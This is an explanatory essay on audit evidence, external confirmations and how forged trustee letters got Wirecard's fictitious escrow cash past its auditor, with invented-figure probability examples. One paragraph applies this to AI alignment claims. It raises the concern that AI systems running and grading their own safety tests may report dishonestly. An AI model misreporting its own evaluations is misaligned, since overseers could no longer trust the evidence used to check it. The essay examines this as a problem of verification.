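# Independent confirmation and developer-produced evidence: what financial auditing offers for checking AI alignment claims

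## What counts as independent evidence in an audit, and why is it ranked higher?

In a financial audit, accountants from outside a company examine its financial statements, which managers prepare to show what the company owns, owes, earns and spends. The auditor gathers evidence about the statements and gives a written opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly under the applicable accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot examine the books themselves and because managers sometimes have reasons to make the figures look better than they are.

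The audited entity, meaning the organisation whose claims the auditor is checking, holds most of the evidence the auditor needs, including ledgers, contracts and bank statements. Auditors use this evidence, but they give more weight to a fact when an outside party confirms it to them directly from its own records. The usual example is a bank's written reply to an auditor about the balance in a client's account. Auditors call this reply an external confirmation and the bank the confirming party.

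Two bodies write the most influential rules on audit evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of companies whose shares trade in the United States. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt with small local changes.

### What the auditor has to establish

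Financial statements contain many claims, most of them implicit. Auditors call these assertions, and *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's American standard on audit evidence, sorts them into five groups. If a company reports $10 million in a bank account, the existence assertion is that the money was there on the date of the statements. Rights and obligations concern whose money it is, since the company might be holding it for a customer. Valuation concerns the amount. Completeness is the assertion that the company has left nothing out, such as a second account or a debt. Presentation and disclosure concern how the statements describe the item, for instance whether they mention that the company has pledged the cash to a lender.

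Evidence for one assertion may have no bearing on another. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, publishes a national edition of the IAASB's standard on audit evidence, ISA 500. This edition, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), uses money owed to suppliers as an example. An auditor who suspects that the entity has overstated these debts can check the recorded ones. Checking them doesn't help an auditor who suspects understatement, because the missing debts were never recorded. That auditor has to look at unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and payments made after the year end. Completeness is also hard to establish from outside sources, since a bank can confirm the accounts it holds but not that the entity has none elsewhere.

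Auditors judge their evidence by quantity, which the standards call sufficiency, and by quality, which they call appropriateness. Quality depends on relevance to the assertion and on reliability. A riskier assertion needs more evidence, and better evidence reduces the amount needed. But under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for that type's poor quality. The auditor must also consider evidence that contradicts the managers. The FRC also treats missing information as evidence in some cases, for example when managers refuse to sign a statement that the auditor has requested.

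The auditor seeks "reasonable assurance", which means reducing the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level rather than eliminating it.

### Inspection, confirmation and reperformance

An auditor could check the hypothetical $10 million in several ways. One is inspection, which means examining a record or a physical asset. Here, the auditor would read the bank statement in the company's files. Inspecting records is quick and works for almost anything recorded on paper or in a database, but its value depends on where the record came from and who could have altered it. Inspecting a physical asset avoids the problem of altered records, but as the FRC points out, seeing a machine is good evidence that it exists, and not necessarily evidence of who owns it or what it is worth.

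For an external confirmation, the auditor writes to the bank and the bank replies in writing directly to the auditor, so the company has no chance to edit the answer. Besides confirming balances, auditors can ask a customer whether the parties have changed the terms of a contract, or whether a side agreement exists that would affect when the company may count a sale as revenue. A confirmation is only as reliable as the auditor's control over the confirmation channel, which is the whole route the request and the answer take between the auditor and the confirming party.

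Reperformance means that the auditor independently carries out a procedure or control that the company's staff originally performed. In the bank example, the auditor might redo the reconciliation, which compares the company's cash ledger with the bank's statement and explains each difference. The auditor then doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result, but the inputs must still be genuine. If someone forged the bank statement, even a flawless reconciliation shows only that the ledger matches the forged statement.

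The PCAOB also lists recalculation (checking arithmetic), analytical procedures (comparing figures with what other data would lead one to expect), inquiry (asking questions) and observation (watching staff carry out a process). It warns that inquiry of company personnel never provides enough evidence for a relevant assertion on its own. It also warns that observation provides evidence only about the time when the auditor is watching, and that people may work differently when watched.

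### The reliability ranking and its exceptions

In AS 1105, the PCAOB ranks types of evidence by how reliable they generally are. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Original documents are more reliable than photocopies, faxes or scans, whose reliability depends on the controls over the copying. ISA 500 has much the same list but also ranks documents above speech. For example, notes written during a meeting are more reliable than someone's later spoken account of it.

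Both lists rank information by where it comes from and what could have happened to it before it reached the auditor. They don't rank procedures, so "confirmation beats inspection" is a loose summary. The people whose claims the auditor is checking have handled any internal record, and a scan may differ from the original page. Each step up the ranking removes one chance for someone with a stake in the result to change the information.

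Independent evidence is more reliable only "in general". In the British text, the FRC describes generalisations about reliability as "subject to important exceptions" and gives two. An independent source may not be knowledgeable, and an expert hired by management may lack objectivity. For example, a clerk at a customer's office who signs the auditor's form without checking the ledger is independent, but the signature is very weak evidence. The PCAOB also requires the auditor to evaluate how far any restrictions or disclaimers that a third party attaches to its evidence reduce that evidence's reliability.

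A source outside the company can still lack independence. ISA 500 distinguishes an external information source, whose information suits a broad range of users, from a "management's expert", whose work helps one company prepare its accounts. An actuarial firm that publishes mortality tables for general use is normally an external information source. If a company commissions the same firm to help determine its pension liability, the firm is a management's expert for that work, and it cannot be both for the same information. American auditors who use the work of a specialist the company employs or engages must similarly assess whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgement through, for example, employment, money, contractual rights or family ties. The greater that ability, the more persuasive the evidence they need about the specialist's work.

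Both standards also treat internal records as more reliable when the controls over them are effective. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment may not also record it, or a computer system that logs every change to an entry. An American auditor who uses company-produced information has to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them, and decide whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. A sales ledger kept under well-tested controls may deserve more trust than a careless reply from a customer. Controls give weaker protection against the people in charge of them. The FRC notes that management may override controls. A finance director with the power to order exceptions to a rule could, for example, use it to order a false entry.

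Auditors therefore look for agreement between sources of different kinds. According to the FRC, consistent evidence from different sources gives more assurance than the same items considered individually. The PCAOB requires auditors to resolve any conflict between sources. Neither board demands forensic skill, and the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. They must change or extend their procedures when conditions suggest that a document may be false, so a good forgery has a fair chance of going undetected if nothing around it looks suspicious.

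### How confirmation became compulsory

Auditors knew about confirmation long before anyone required it. In the release that introduced its current confirmation standard, the PCAOB (2023) traced the idea to Robert Montgomery's 1912 textbook *Auditing Theory and Practice*. Montgomery noted the importance of confirming bank deposits, accounts receivable (money customers owe) and demand notes (loans that must be repaid whenever the lender asks).

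The confirmation requirement came out of a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company that fraudulently reported inventories and receivables. Its auditors carried out other procedures but not confirmation, and they failed to detect the fraud. People inside a company can support a false receivable fairly easily, because whoever invents the sale can also write the invoice and the shipping note, but it is harder for them to produce a reply from a customer who never bought anything.

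In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants, the forerunner of today's professional body for American accountants, responded with Statement on Auditing Procedure No. 1, which required auditors to confirm receivables directly with customers in every independent audit unless they could show that one of certain exceptions applied. From 1942 until the early 1970s, auditors who had not confirmed receivables also had to disclose this in the audit report.

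The PCAOB's current standard, adopted in 2023, keeps the duty to confirm receivables and adds the PCAOB's first specific requirement for cash held by third parties. For fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, an auditor must confirm such cash or obtain the evidence by directly accessing information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains. Many of the larger firms already recommended or required confirmation of bank accounts in their own manuals. The older rule emphasized receivables because the fraud that prompted it involved them, but later frauds took other forms, such as the fictitious cash in escrow accounts at the German payments company Wirecard.

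### Outside information that arrives through the company

Much of the evidence auditors read is partly internal and partly external. Purchase orders from customers, shipping documents and records of cash receipts may start outside the company, but auditors usually get them from the company's own systems, so the company has had an opportunity to alter them.

In June 2024, the PCAOB added paragraph .10A to AS 1105 to cover electronic information that a company received from an external source and then gave to the auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor must then either test the information for modifications and evaluate their effect, or test the controls over its handling. The paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for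 companies that report by calendar year, it first applies to their 2026 accounts.

Commenters asked for guidance on the testing step, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves the PCAOB's rules, encouraged the board to issue some. The PCAOB responded with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). Under this policy, the PCAOB will not treat the absence of separate testing as a violation if the auditor concludes that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. To decide this, the auditor weighs the assessed risk, the importance of the information and the results of other procedures.

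This is a sensible way to save work when a company handles thousands of routine orders. It is less suitable when fraud is a concern, because the auditor's estimate of how likely tampering is may rest on what the company has shown the auditor. Testing for modification also can't catch an order from a customer who does not exist. It can catch an altered purchase order because an original exists somewhere with a different number on it, but an invented order has no original, so the auditor can catch it only by looking into the source.

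### The IAASB's 2026 proposals

The international rules are also changing. On 5 August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 500 and two related standards, with comments due by 15 December 2026. The board had consulted on an earlier draft of ISA 500 in 2022, then paused the project to give more attention to technology and internal controls.

ISA 500 currently requires auditors to "consider" the relevance and reliability of information, and the new draft would require them to "evaluate" both. According to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, auditors would look at the source of the information and at one or more of five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias, and credibility. The IAASB intends auditors to choose the attributes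 that matter for the purpose of the procedure, not to treat the list as a checklist.

Auditors would still have to evaluate, as far as necessary, the accuracy and completeness of information produced by the entity. The draft guidance counts information as produced by the entity if the entity generated it internally, or obtained it from outside and then processed it or incorporated it into its own information system. A customer's order would thus count as the entity's information once it had been entered into the entity's database. This definition is stricter than everyday usage, and it fits the ranking, because a figure's outside origin gives little assurance once the figure has been in the entity's own system.

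The draft also adds a duty to obtain evidence about the reliability of information, either by testing the controls that address it or by performing other procedures. Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied audit procedures to it, so a file would not qualify just because the client had provided it.

The proposals on forged documents respond to the longest-running complaints. For years the ISAs stated that, without reason to believe otherwise, "the auditor may accept records and documents as genuine". The IAASB has already deleted this sentence from its revised fraud standard but kept it in the guidance to a more general one. The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB, 2026), which supervises the IAASB's work, reported concern about what the remaining sentence implied for auditors' scepticism. It observed that in some major recent scandals auditors failed to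 deal with falsified documents, and that people now expect audits to include some procedures against that risk. The August draft would remove the sentence from the general guidance too. The PIOB also welcomed the plan to encourage auditors, where appropriate, to seek outside sources that could corroborate or contradict the client's evidence.

It is uncertain how much the draft guidance would change practice. It does not require auditors to consider the authenticity of every record, so much still depends on which records an auditor decides to examine further. The XRB's *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), a consultation document from New Zealand's standard-setter, anticipates additional work in some audits and proportionately higher costs for small practices.

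The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) puts the final ISA 500 in the last quarter of 2027. The board proposes an interval of at least 18 months after approval, so auditors would first apply the standard to accounting periods beginning around the middle of 2029. The work plan's target for the final ISA 505, the standard on external confirmations, is the first quarter of 2028. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) reports that the board discussed a first full draft of ISA 505 in September 2026 and scheduled its review of an exposure draft for December. If the board approves that draft, public consultation will open in February 2027.

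### What an independent source adds, in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows why auditors care so much about the source of evidence. Suppose an auditor faces 10,000 reported bank balances, of which 500 (5%) are fake. Suppose also that 95% of the true balances are confirmed, and the rest are not, for reasons such as lost letters and slow replies. Then 9,025 of the 9,500 true balances are confirmed.

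The remaining number the auditor needs is the share of fake balances that would pass the same check. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a balance is fake after it has passed is

P(fake | passed) = fake balances that pass ÷ (fake balances that pass + true balances that pass).

If the fraudsters can't influence the banks, the banks might confirm perhaps 1% of the fake balances by mistake. Then 5 of the 9,030 confirmed balances are fake, or about 0.06%. Suppose the auditor relies on the company's own papers instead. They support true balances just as often, but a company that invents a balance will usually invent the paperwork too, so suppose they also support 90% of the fakes. Then 450 fakes pass, and the chance that a supported balance is fake is 4.7%, hardly lower than the 5% at the start.

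In the third case, the confirmation only looks independent. Suppose half of the fraudsters control the confirmation channel, for example by supplying a false address for the bank, and produce replies 95% of the time, as real banks do. The other half still succeed 1% of the time. Then 240 fakes pass, and the chance that a confirmed balance is fake is 2.6%.

| Evidence the auditor receives (invented figures) | Fake balances that pass, of 500 | True balances that pass, of 9,500 | Chance that a passing balance is fake |
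|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation; no fraudster controls the channel | 5 | 9,025 | 0.06% |
| Confirmation; a tenth of fraudsters control it | 52 | 9,025 | 0.57% |
| Confirmation; half of fraudsters control it | 240 | 9,025 | 2.6% |
| Company papers only | 450 | 9,025 | 4.7% |

The rows differ only in how often a fake balance passes. True balances pass equally often in all of them, so an auditor who judged these kinds of evidence by their record with honest companies would find no difference. Even if only a tenth of fraudsters control the channel, the remaining risk is about ten times what it is when none do.

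Changing the 5% would not alter the comparison. Whatever the starting odds that a balance is fake, a confirmation through a sound channel divides them by 95, company papers by about 1.06, and the half-compromised channel by about 2.

Repeating the request does not help much either. If the auditor sends a second request through the half-compromised channel and receives another confirmation, the chance of a fake falls only from 2.59% to 2.56%, because nearly all the fakes that passed the first time belong to fraudsters who can answer again. This is the reason for the rule that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. A request through a channel that the fraudsters do not control would reduce the chance far more.

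A missing reply is also evidence. In the sound-channel case, 495 fake balances and 475 true ones go unconfirmed, so an unconfirmed balance is slightly more likely than not to be fake. An auditor who ignores the bank's failure to reply and relies on the company's papers instead loses much of the benefit of asking.

To deserve its higher rank, a source must therefore be outside the company and also stay independent when the company is lying. A bank does not meet this standard if a dishonest client can intercept or replace its answers, even if it answers accurately for honest clients.

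Claims about the safety of AI systems raise the same problem. Developers support these claims largely with tests that they design and run themselves, which an auditor would class as entity-generated evidence. Some of this is alignment evidence, meaning tests, analyses and records offered to show that an AI system does not pursue aims its developers did not intend. AI systems increasingly run those tests, grade the answers and write up the results, so their honesty is now in doubt as well as the developer's. An auditor can check a bank balance with the bank, which keeps its own record of the account, but for many claims about a model's alignment it is not obvious that anyone outside the developer keeps a record.

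## How does an auditor obtain an external confirmation?

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which replaced a standard more than 30 years old, from when auditors mailed paper forms. The auditor chooses what to confirm, finds someone outside the company who knows the facts, sends them a request, receives their answer directly and judges whether it is reliable. If no reliable answer comes, the auditor usually has to find evidence some other way.

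Only a written reply to the auditor, on paper or electronic, counts as a confirmation. The PCAOB treats a video recording of a call with the confirming party as a nonresponse. It disagreed with a commenter on the draft who argued that such a recording was no less reliable than a letter. The auditor may still consider the recording when deciding how much other work to do.

Take again the company that reports $10 million in a bank account, and suppose that its financial year ends on 31 December.

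### Choosing the account and the confirming party

The auditor starts from the company's list of bank accounts and doesn't have to confirm every one. According to the PCAOB, an auditor might choose accounts with large balances or many transactions, or accounts opened or closed during the year. In choosing, the auditor has to take into account how the company manages its cash and the substance of its dealings with outside parties. The $10 million account is the company's largest, so the auditor selects it.

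The company's internal auditors may help with some of the work, but the outside auditor must select the items, send the requests and receive the replies. When the board proposed this rule, many internal auditors objected that it cast doubt on their competence and objectivity. The board replied that it had not intended to question either, and kept the rule.

The confirming party must know the facts, and the auditor must consider anything that comes to light about its motives. For example, staff at a supplier that sells most of its goods to one company may give in to that company's pressure to sign a false statement. The auditor should also consider who provided the information about a confirming party. In an example from the PCAOB, managers who want to hide how much the company owes try to avoid a confirmation request by telling the auditor that the creditor is unlikely to respond.

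The request also needs an address. The company typically supplies it, so a dishonest company may give a false one. Auditors must determine that each request is properly addressed, but the PCAOB does not prescribe a method. Some auditors compare the address with the street address or email domain on the confirming party's website. One commenter opposed any specific duty to check addresses, arguing that it would not deter people intent on deceiving auditors. The check may not deter fraudsters who are willing to build a fake website, but it takes little effort and catches cruder attempts.

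### Positive, blank-form and negative requests

A positive request asks the confirming party to reply in every case. It often states the information, such as a balance of $10 million on 31 December, and asks whether the recipient agrees. A busy employee may sign without looking anything up. A blank form is a positive request that leaves out the amount, so the recipient has to supply it. Blank forms may provide more reliable evidence, but they take more effort to answer, so fewer recipients may reply. The auditor then has to obtain the missing evidence by other means. In the example, the auditor sends the bank a blank form.

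In a negative request, the auditor states the information and asks the recipient to reply only if they disagree. Silence could mean that the recipient checked the figure and agreed, or that they never opened the letter. Suppose that 30% of customers would read such a letter and object to an error. The auditor would then get no reply every time the balance is correct and 70% of the time when it is wrong, so silence divides the odds of an error by only about 1.4. If the customer doesn't exist, nobody can object, so silence provides no evidence about the balance.

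Under the old American standard, auditors could rely on negative requests when risk was low, the balances were small and numerous, and they had no reason to expect recipients to ignore the letters, though they had to consider doing other work as well. The PCAOB now treats negative requests alone as insufficient for any assertion. Auditors may still use them to supplement other procedures, for instance when they have tested the company's controls, the items are small and similar, and they have good reason to expect few errors.

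Auditors have typically used negative requests to check that a bank has recorded everything it owes its depositors. Negative requests suit this purpose better than most others, because a depositor whose recorded balance is too low has a reason to complain.

### Keeping control of the channel

Company staff must not handle the request or the reply, but some confirming parties answer only if the request carries the company's authorisation (AUASB, *ASA 505 External Confirmations*, 2009). ASA 505 is the Australian edition of ISA 505, the IAASB's standard on confirmations, and conforms with it.

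Much of this correspondence now passes through an intermediary, a firm that carries requests and replies electronically. Many American banks, and a growing number elsewhere, answer auditors only this way. If the intermediary checks the identity and address of each confirming party, it is harder for the company to give the auditor a false address. But the intermediary's own staff or systems could also alter a message.

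Before using an intermediary, the auditor must therefore:

- understand its controls against interception and alteration
- determine whether those controls are well designed and work in practice
- assess whether the company could override them, for example through ownership, a business relationship or contractual rights.

For the first two steps, auditors often use a report by an independent accountant on the intermediary's controls. The report may cover a period that ends before the auditor sends the requests. If so, the auditor has to consider how much time has passed and what has changed, and decide whether to do more testing. The PCAOB sets no maximum time between the end of that period and the requests.

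An auditor can sometimes use an intermediary despite a faulty control. If the accountant's report shows that an access control failed, the auditor may be able to test other controls that compensate for it, or check computer logs for evidence that nobody gained unauthorised access. Asking the intermediary's staff for reassurance is not enough. But if the company can override the controls, the auditor cannot use the intermediary, however good the controls are. The auditor must write to the bank directly or, if that is impossible, use alternative procedures.

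### Judging the reply

When a reply arrives, the auditor has to consider any sign that someone intercepted or altered it. The PCAOB lists three examples: the reply comes from a different address from the one on the request, it doesn't identify the confirming party, or it contains nothing linking it to the auditor's request. Such signs can have innocent explanations. A bank may, for instance, answer all auditors from one central mailbox. The auditor has to establish that this is the reason, for example by telephoning the bank. The call is only useful if the number comes from somewhere other than the reply or the company.

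If the auditor can't determine that a reply is reliable, they must use alternative procedures. An unreliable reply may also be a sign of fraud, and the auditor may have to reconsider the risks in the rest of the audit. The AUASB adds that getting more or fewer replies than expected can also indicate fraud. The number may be high because a fraudster answering for invented customers may be more likely to reply than real customers are.

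Suppose the bank replies from the correct address and gives the balance as $10.3 million. Any difference between a reply and the company's information is an exception, even if it concerns something the auditor did not ask about. The company's finance staff explain that they wrote a $300,000 cheque on 30 December and deducted it from the ledger that day, but the supplier had not yet cashed it. Such differences are common, but the auditor should not simply accept the staff's explanation. To rule out a misstatement, the auditor generally examines outside information, such as the bank's record of the cheque clearing in January.

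In a PCAOB example, a customer reports owing $18,000 on an invoice for $20,000. The customer had overpaid another invoice and applied the extra $2,000 to this one, while the company had applied it differently. The accounts are correct, but the auditor has to look at evidence from the customer, such as purchase orders and payments, as well as the company's invoices. The auditor must also consider whether the discrepancy reveals a weakness in the company's controls, since even a clerical error or a difference in timing may do so.

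### When no reliable reply comes

A confirming party may refuse to answer, answer only by telephone, or never receive the request. If a positive request gets no reply, the auditor must follow up, though an automated reminder is enough. If the bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the bank to resend it directly to the auditor, and cannot accept a copy that the company forwards.

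Some kinds of customer often do not reply. Many people distrust unexpected requests for financial information, and many banks advise their customers not to answer them. Some large retailers and defence contractors have a policy of not responding to auditors. For receivables, if past experience suggests that obtaining direct evidence is not feasible, the auditor may instead use outside information that the company has received, such as customers' later payments, carriers' shipping documents or signed contracts, but internal records alone are not enough.

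Auditors look for similar evidence as an alternative procedure when an individual request fails. A later payment is useful evidence of a debt because it suggests that somebody was willing to pay the debt.

Alternative procedures aren't always necessary. In one example from the PCAOB, an auditor requests confirmation of 50 invoices and receives 45 satisfactory replies. The auditor finds other evidence for two of the remaining five and leaves three unresolved. This is acceptable only if the auditor would reach the same conclusion after treating those three invoices as entirely false and projecting that error rate onto all the invoices from which the sample came. Otherwise, the auditor has to do more work. If the auditor still can't get sufficient evidence, they must consider the effect on the audit opinion.

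### The new rule for cash

The new rule covers cash and cash equivalents (short-term investments that a company can easily turn into a known amount of cash) held by any third party, including non-banks such as money transfer companies. It applies only when cash is a "significant account", meaning there is a reasonable possibility that the account contains an error large enough to matter to readers of the financial statements.

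Under the rule, the auditor can access the outside party's records directly instead of obtaining a confirmation. For example, the bank might give the auditor a read-only login to the company's account on the bank's secure website. The PCAOB does not call this confirmation, but considers it at least as persuasive because the auditor sees the outside party's information first-hand.

If the company provides the login details, or its staff log in while the auditor watches, the PCAOB counts this only as an alternative procedure for when a confirmation request has failed. The auditor might also have to verify that the website belongs to the bank. The balance shown may be the same as if the bank had provided the login details, but the company has more opportunity to direct the auditor to a false page.

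Several audit firms wanted to be able to skip confirming cash when other evidence would be sufficient. The board added the direct-access option, but it did not make an exception for cash that is not feasible to confirm, as it did for receivables. If cash or receivables carry a significant risk and the auditor has neither confirmed them nor used direct access, the auditor must tell the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit.

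The AICPA, the professional body whose standards govern audits of private American companies, is adding a similar rule. For periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, auditors will have to confirm cash held by third parties unless certain conditions exist, according to Deloitte's *AICPA Releases Standard on External Confirmations* (2026).

### ISA 505 and management's refusal

ISA 505 sets out much the same sequence of choosing, sending, receiving and evaluating. The current version dates from September 2008. As background to that revision, the IAASB's web page *External Confirmations* reports that recent experience had indicated that confirmations might not always be as reliable as expected.

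The international rules are less specific about when to confirm. Auditors must consider whether to use confirmations, but ISA 505 doesn't single out cash or receivables. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, a guide from a British accountancy body, warns that auditors could be challenged if they rely on weaker evidence for something they could have confirmed directly. If the auditor has decided that only a reply will provide enough evidence, alternative procedures cannot replace it, and a missing reply may affect the audit opinion.

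ISA 505 still allows negative requests as the only detailed test of an assertion if four conditions hold: the risk is low and the auditor has evidence that the relevant controls work; the items are small, similar and numerous; the auditor expects very few exceptions; and nothing suggests that recipients will ignore the request. CPA Ireland (2024) reported that Ireland's revised edition of the standard prohibits negative confirmations.

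ISA 505 is more explicit than the American standard about refusals by management. The finance director in the example might ask the auditor not to write to the bank because the company is renegotiating a loan there. Disputes and negotiations are common reasons for such requests, and some are legitimate. The auditor must ask for the reason and look for evidence that it is valid, which here might mean reading the correspondence about the loan. The auditor must also consider whether the refusal changes the risk of fraud, and perform alternative procedures.

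If management's refusal is unreasonable, or the alternative procedures do not produce reliable evidence, the auditor must inform those responsible for overseeing the company and decide how this affects the audit opinion. Management would find it hard to justify blocking a routine question about a year-end balance on the ground that it might upset a loan negotiation.

The PCAOB left refusals out of its confirmation standard because its other standards already cover them. Under those standards, an auditor must tell the audit committee about unreasonable restrictions and consider whether the limits on the audit affect the opinion. A refusal may also be relevant to the auditor's assessment of fraud risk.

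### What the bank's reply establishes

If the company allows the request and the reply is genuine, the auditor has good evidence that the account existed and held $10.3 million on 31 December. After tracing the $300,000 cheque, the auditor can reconcile this balance with the $10 million in the company's accounts. If the bank also names the account holder and reports any claims on the money, the reply helps establish whose money it is.

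A bank's confirmation of an account balance does not establish that the company could spend the money freely unless the auditor also asks about restrictions. The company might have agreed to keep a minimum balance in return for a loan, for example. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to consider asking the same bank about such arrangements, and about loans, credit lines and guarantees. But the bank may not know about a loan from another lender, and if the company has hidden that loan, the auditor may not know whom to ask.

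A balance confirmation is also limited to a single date. Suppose the company borrowed $8 million from a private lender on 30 December, recorded the money as payments from customers, and repaid it on 3 January. The bank would accurately confirm the 31 December balance, but the accounts would hide an $8 million debt. The bank's transaction records for the days around the year end would show the money arriving and leaving, but a request for a single balance does not cover them.

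The reply also doesn't show how the company earned the money. A company might secretly lend cash to a friendly customer, who returns it as payment for goods that never existed, so the cash in the bank is real even though the sale is fake. When a complex or unusual transaction carries a significant risk, auditors must consider asking the other party to confirm the risky terms, including any side agreement. But a customer who is part of the scheme may send a false answer, even through a secure channel.

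## How did Wirecard get false escrow balances past its auditor?

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments for merchants. It started in 1999 by handling payments for gambling and pornography websites and rose to the DAX, Germany's index of leading companies, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. In 2018 investors valued it at €24 billion. In June 2020 it disclosed that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist, and within days it filed for insolvency. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had given it unqualified audit opinions (those without reservations) for close to a decade, according to The Irish Times (2024).

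The missing money was supposedly in escrow accounts, in which a trustee holds money for others until agreed conditions are met. For years the main evidence for it was letters from the trustee, 13 of which a Singapore court has found to be false. Other parts of this account rest on testimony in a Munich criminal trial that has not reached a verdict. The chief witness, Oliver Bellenhaus, ran Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary and is also a defendant. Defendants who cooperate may hope for lighter sentences, so his testimony deserves some caution where no document or court finding supports it.

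### The business that supposedly produced the money

Wirecard called the business third-party acquiring. An acquirer is a firm that accepts card payments on a merchant's behalf. Wirecard said that in some markets it referred merchants to partner firms in Asia, which processed the payments for it.

The accounting firm KPMG examined this business for Wirecard's supervisory board, the body that oversees a German company's managers. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes contracts between three partners and three Wirecard subsidiaries, in Dubai, Ireland and Germany. Merchants paid a fee for each transaction. Wirecard counted the whole fee as revenue and the partner's commission as a cost, and the partner owed it the difference. For example, if merchants paid €100 in fees and the partner kept €60, the partner would owe Wirecard €40.

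Wirecard had promised to cover its partners' losses, for example when cardholders reversed payments or card networks imposed penalties. As collateral for that promise, the partners supposedly paid most of what they owed Wirecard, such as the €40, into escrow accounts instead of Wirecard's own bank account. This gave Wirecard a commercial explanation for why its profits were piling up in accounts that it did not hold itself.

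The Financial Times (FT) obtained an internal Wirecard spreadsheet for 2016 in which these three partners contributed €290 million of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or 95% of the group's total. They also contributed just over half of its revenue. If the escrow money was fictitious, most of the profit probably was too.

In a genuine escrow arrangement, an auditor needs confirmation from two outside parties. The bank can confirm how much money is in the account, and the trustee can confirm whose it is. The bank might not know whose money the trustee is holding. When KPMG later saw statements for accounts in a trustee's name, they did not mention Wirecard.

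### March 2016: a truthful reply

The trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, an accounting firm in Singapore. Wirecard's accounts for 2015 included about €150 million in escrow accounts that Citadelle supposedly oversaw. According to documents the FT reviewed for an article carried by The Irish Times, EY wrote to Citadelle in February and March 2016, asking it to confirm the balances for the whole group and split them by company.

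In late March a Citadelle director, R Shanmugaratnam (Shan Rajaratnam in the FT's reports), correctly stated in a written reply that Citadelle had held "no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries" in its accounts on 31 December 2015. The FT attributes this slip to poor coordination between people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich.

On 29 March EY emailed Wirecard and asked it to "clarify the matter". Bellenhaus told the Munich court that Citadelle's answer "caused a lot of action" inside the company because it could have exposed the fraud. He said the job of resolving the problem went to Stephan von Erffa, Wirecard's head of accounting.

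Von Erffa replied to EY that the trustee's answer referred only to "direct cash", not "trustee cash". He added that EY would "surely" receive a second confirmation, because Citadelle always handled these matters in two departments. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors that they did not know what von Erffa meant by "direct cash".

Citadelle sent Wirecard a second email the same day, this time confirming that it held the €150 million in escrow. According to people familiar with the details, Shanmugaratnam also confirmed the balance to EY. EY declined to comment.

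Von Erffa's explanation was conceivable but doubtful. A firm that manages money for clients could have separate departments for its own accounts and for trusts, and a clerk in the wrong department could give a wrong answer. But EY had asked about the whole group's balances, and the director's denial covered all of Wirecard's subsidiaries. It is also odd for a company to know in advance that an independent party is about to change its answer.

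Citadelle's denial was an exception, so EY needed outside evidence to resolve it, such as the bank's statements or the bank's own confirmation. The second reply was weaker evidence than the first, because by then Wirecard knew about the problem and could have influenced the trustee.

Even after the second reply, an auditor had reason to be more suspicious than before the denial. Suppose 1 in 200 honest trustees would mistakenly deny holding the money and then correct themselves, and 1 in 20 trustees involved in a fraud would do the same. A denial followed by a correction would then multiply the odds of fraud by ten, so an auditor who had put the chance of fraud at 5% should raise it to about a third. These rates are guesses, but the chance of fraud rises as long as dishonest trustees are more likely than honest ones to contradict themselves in this way.

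### The 13 letters

The false confirmations continued for two more years. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026), Shanmugaratnam issued 13 false letters between March 2016 and April 2018, telling Wirecard, its subsidiaries and its auditors that Citadelle had held over €1.1 billion of Wirecard's money in escrow.

The Singapore court found that he intended to deceive the recipients. He wanted to keep a business relationship with two Wirecard executives, Bellenhaus and Jan Marsalek, and with James Henry O'Sullivan, a British national whose Singapore companies bought secretarial services from Citadelle. The court also found that O'Sullivan had instigated five of the letters.

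Bellenhaus testified in Munich that in later years he created fake bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name. The documents then went to Citadelle, which sent them to EY. If he is right, EY's confirmations came from the correct outside party at the correct address, but an executive of the audited company had written them. Checking the address or looking for signs of interception would not have revealed this.

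KPMG also found a weakness in Wirecard's own bookkeeping. Its report does not name the trustee it calls "Trustee 1", but the description matches Citadelle. Each quarter this trustee sent a letter with a single balance for each Wirecard company and no list of transactions. Wirecard's accountants adjusted their ledger to the new balance in one entry and did not track individual payments into the escrow accounts.

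KPMG compared Wirecard's ledger with the balances that the trustee had confirmed to EY and found no discrepancies. The match was almost inevitable, because Wirecard had copied its figures from the trustee's letters, and the trustee had no real account to record.

EY also had balance confirmations in which the partner firms agreed with Wirecard about how much they owed it at the end of each year. KPMG considered these insufficient for its purposes because they covered only the dealings between Wirecard and each partner, not those with the merchants or cardholders whose payments had supposedly generated the money. EY's files therefore contained support for Wirecard's figures from several outside parties, but all of them were part of the arrangement in question.

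### The bank in Singapore

The escrow accounts were supposedly at OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks. For several years EY did not ask OCBC for crucial account information, according to The Irish Times. EY has pointed to bank secrecy rules in Singapore and argued that the law obliged it to use what the trustee told it.

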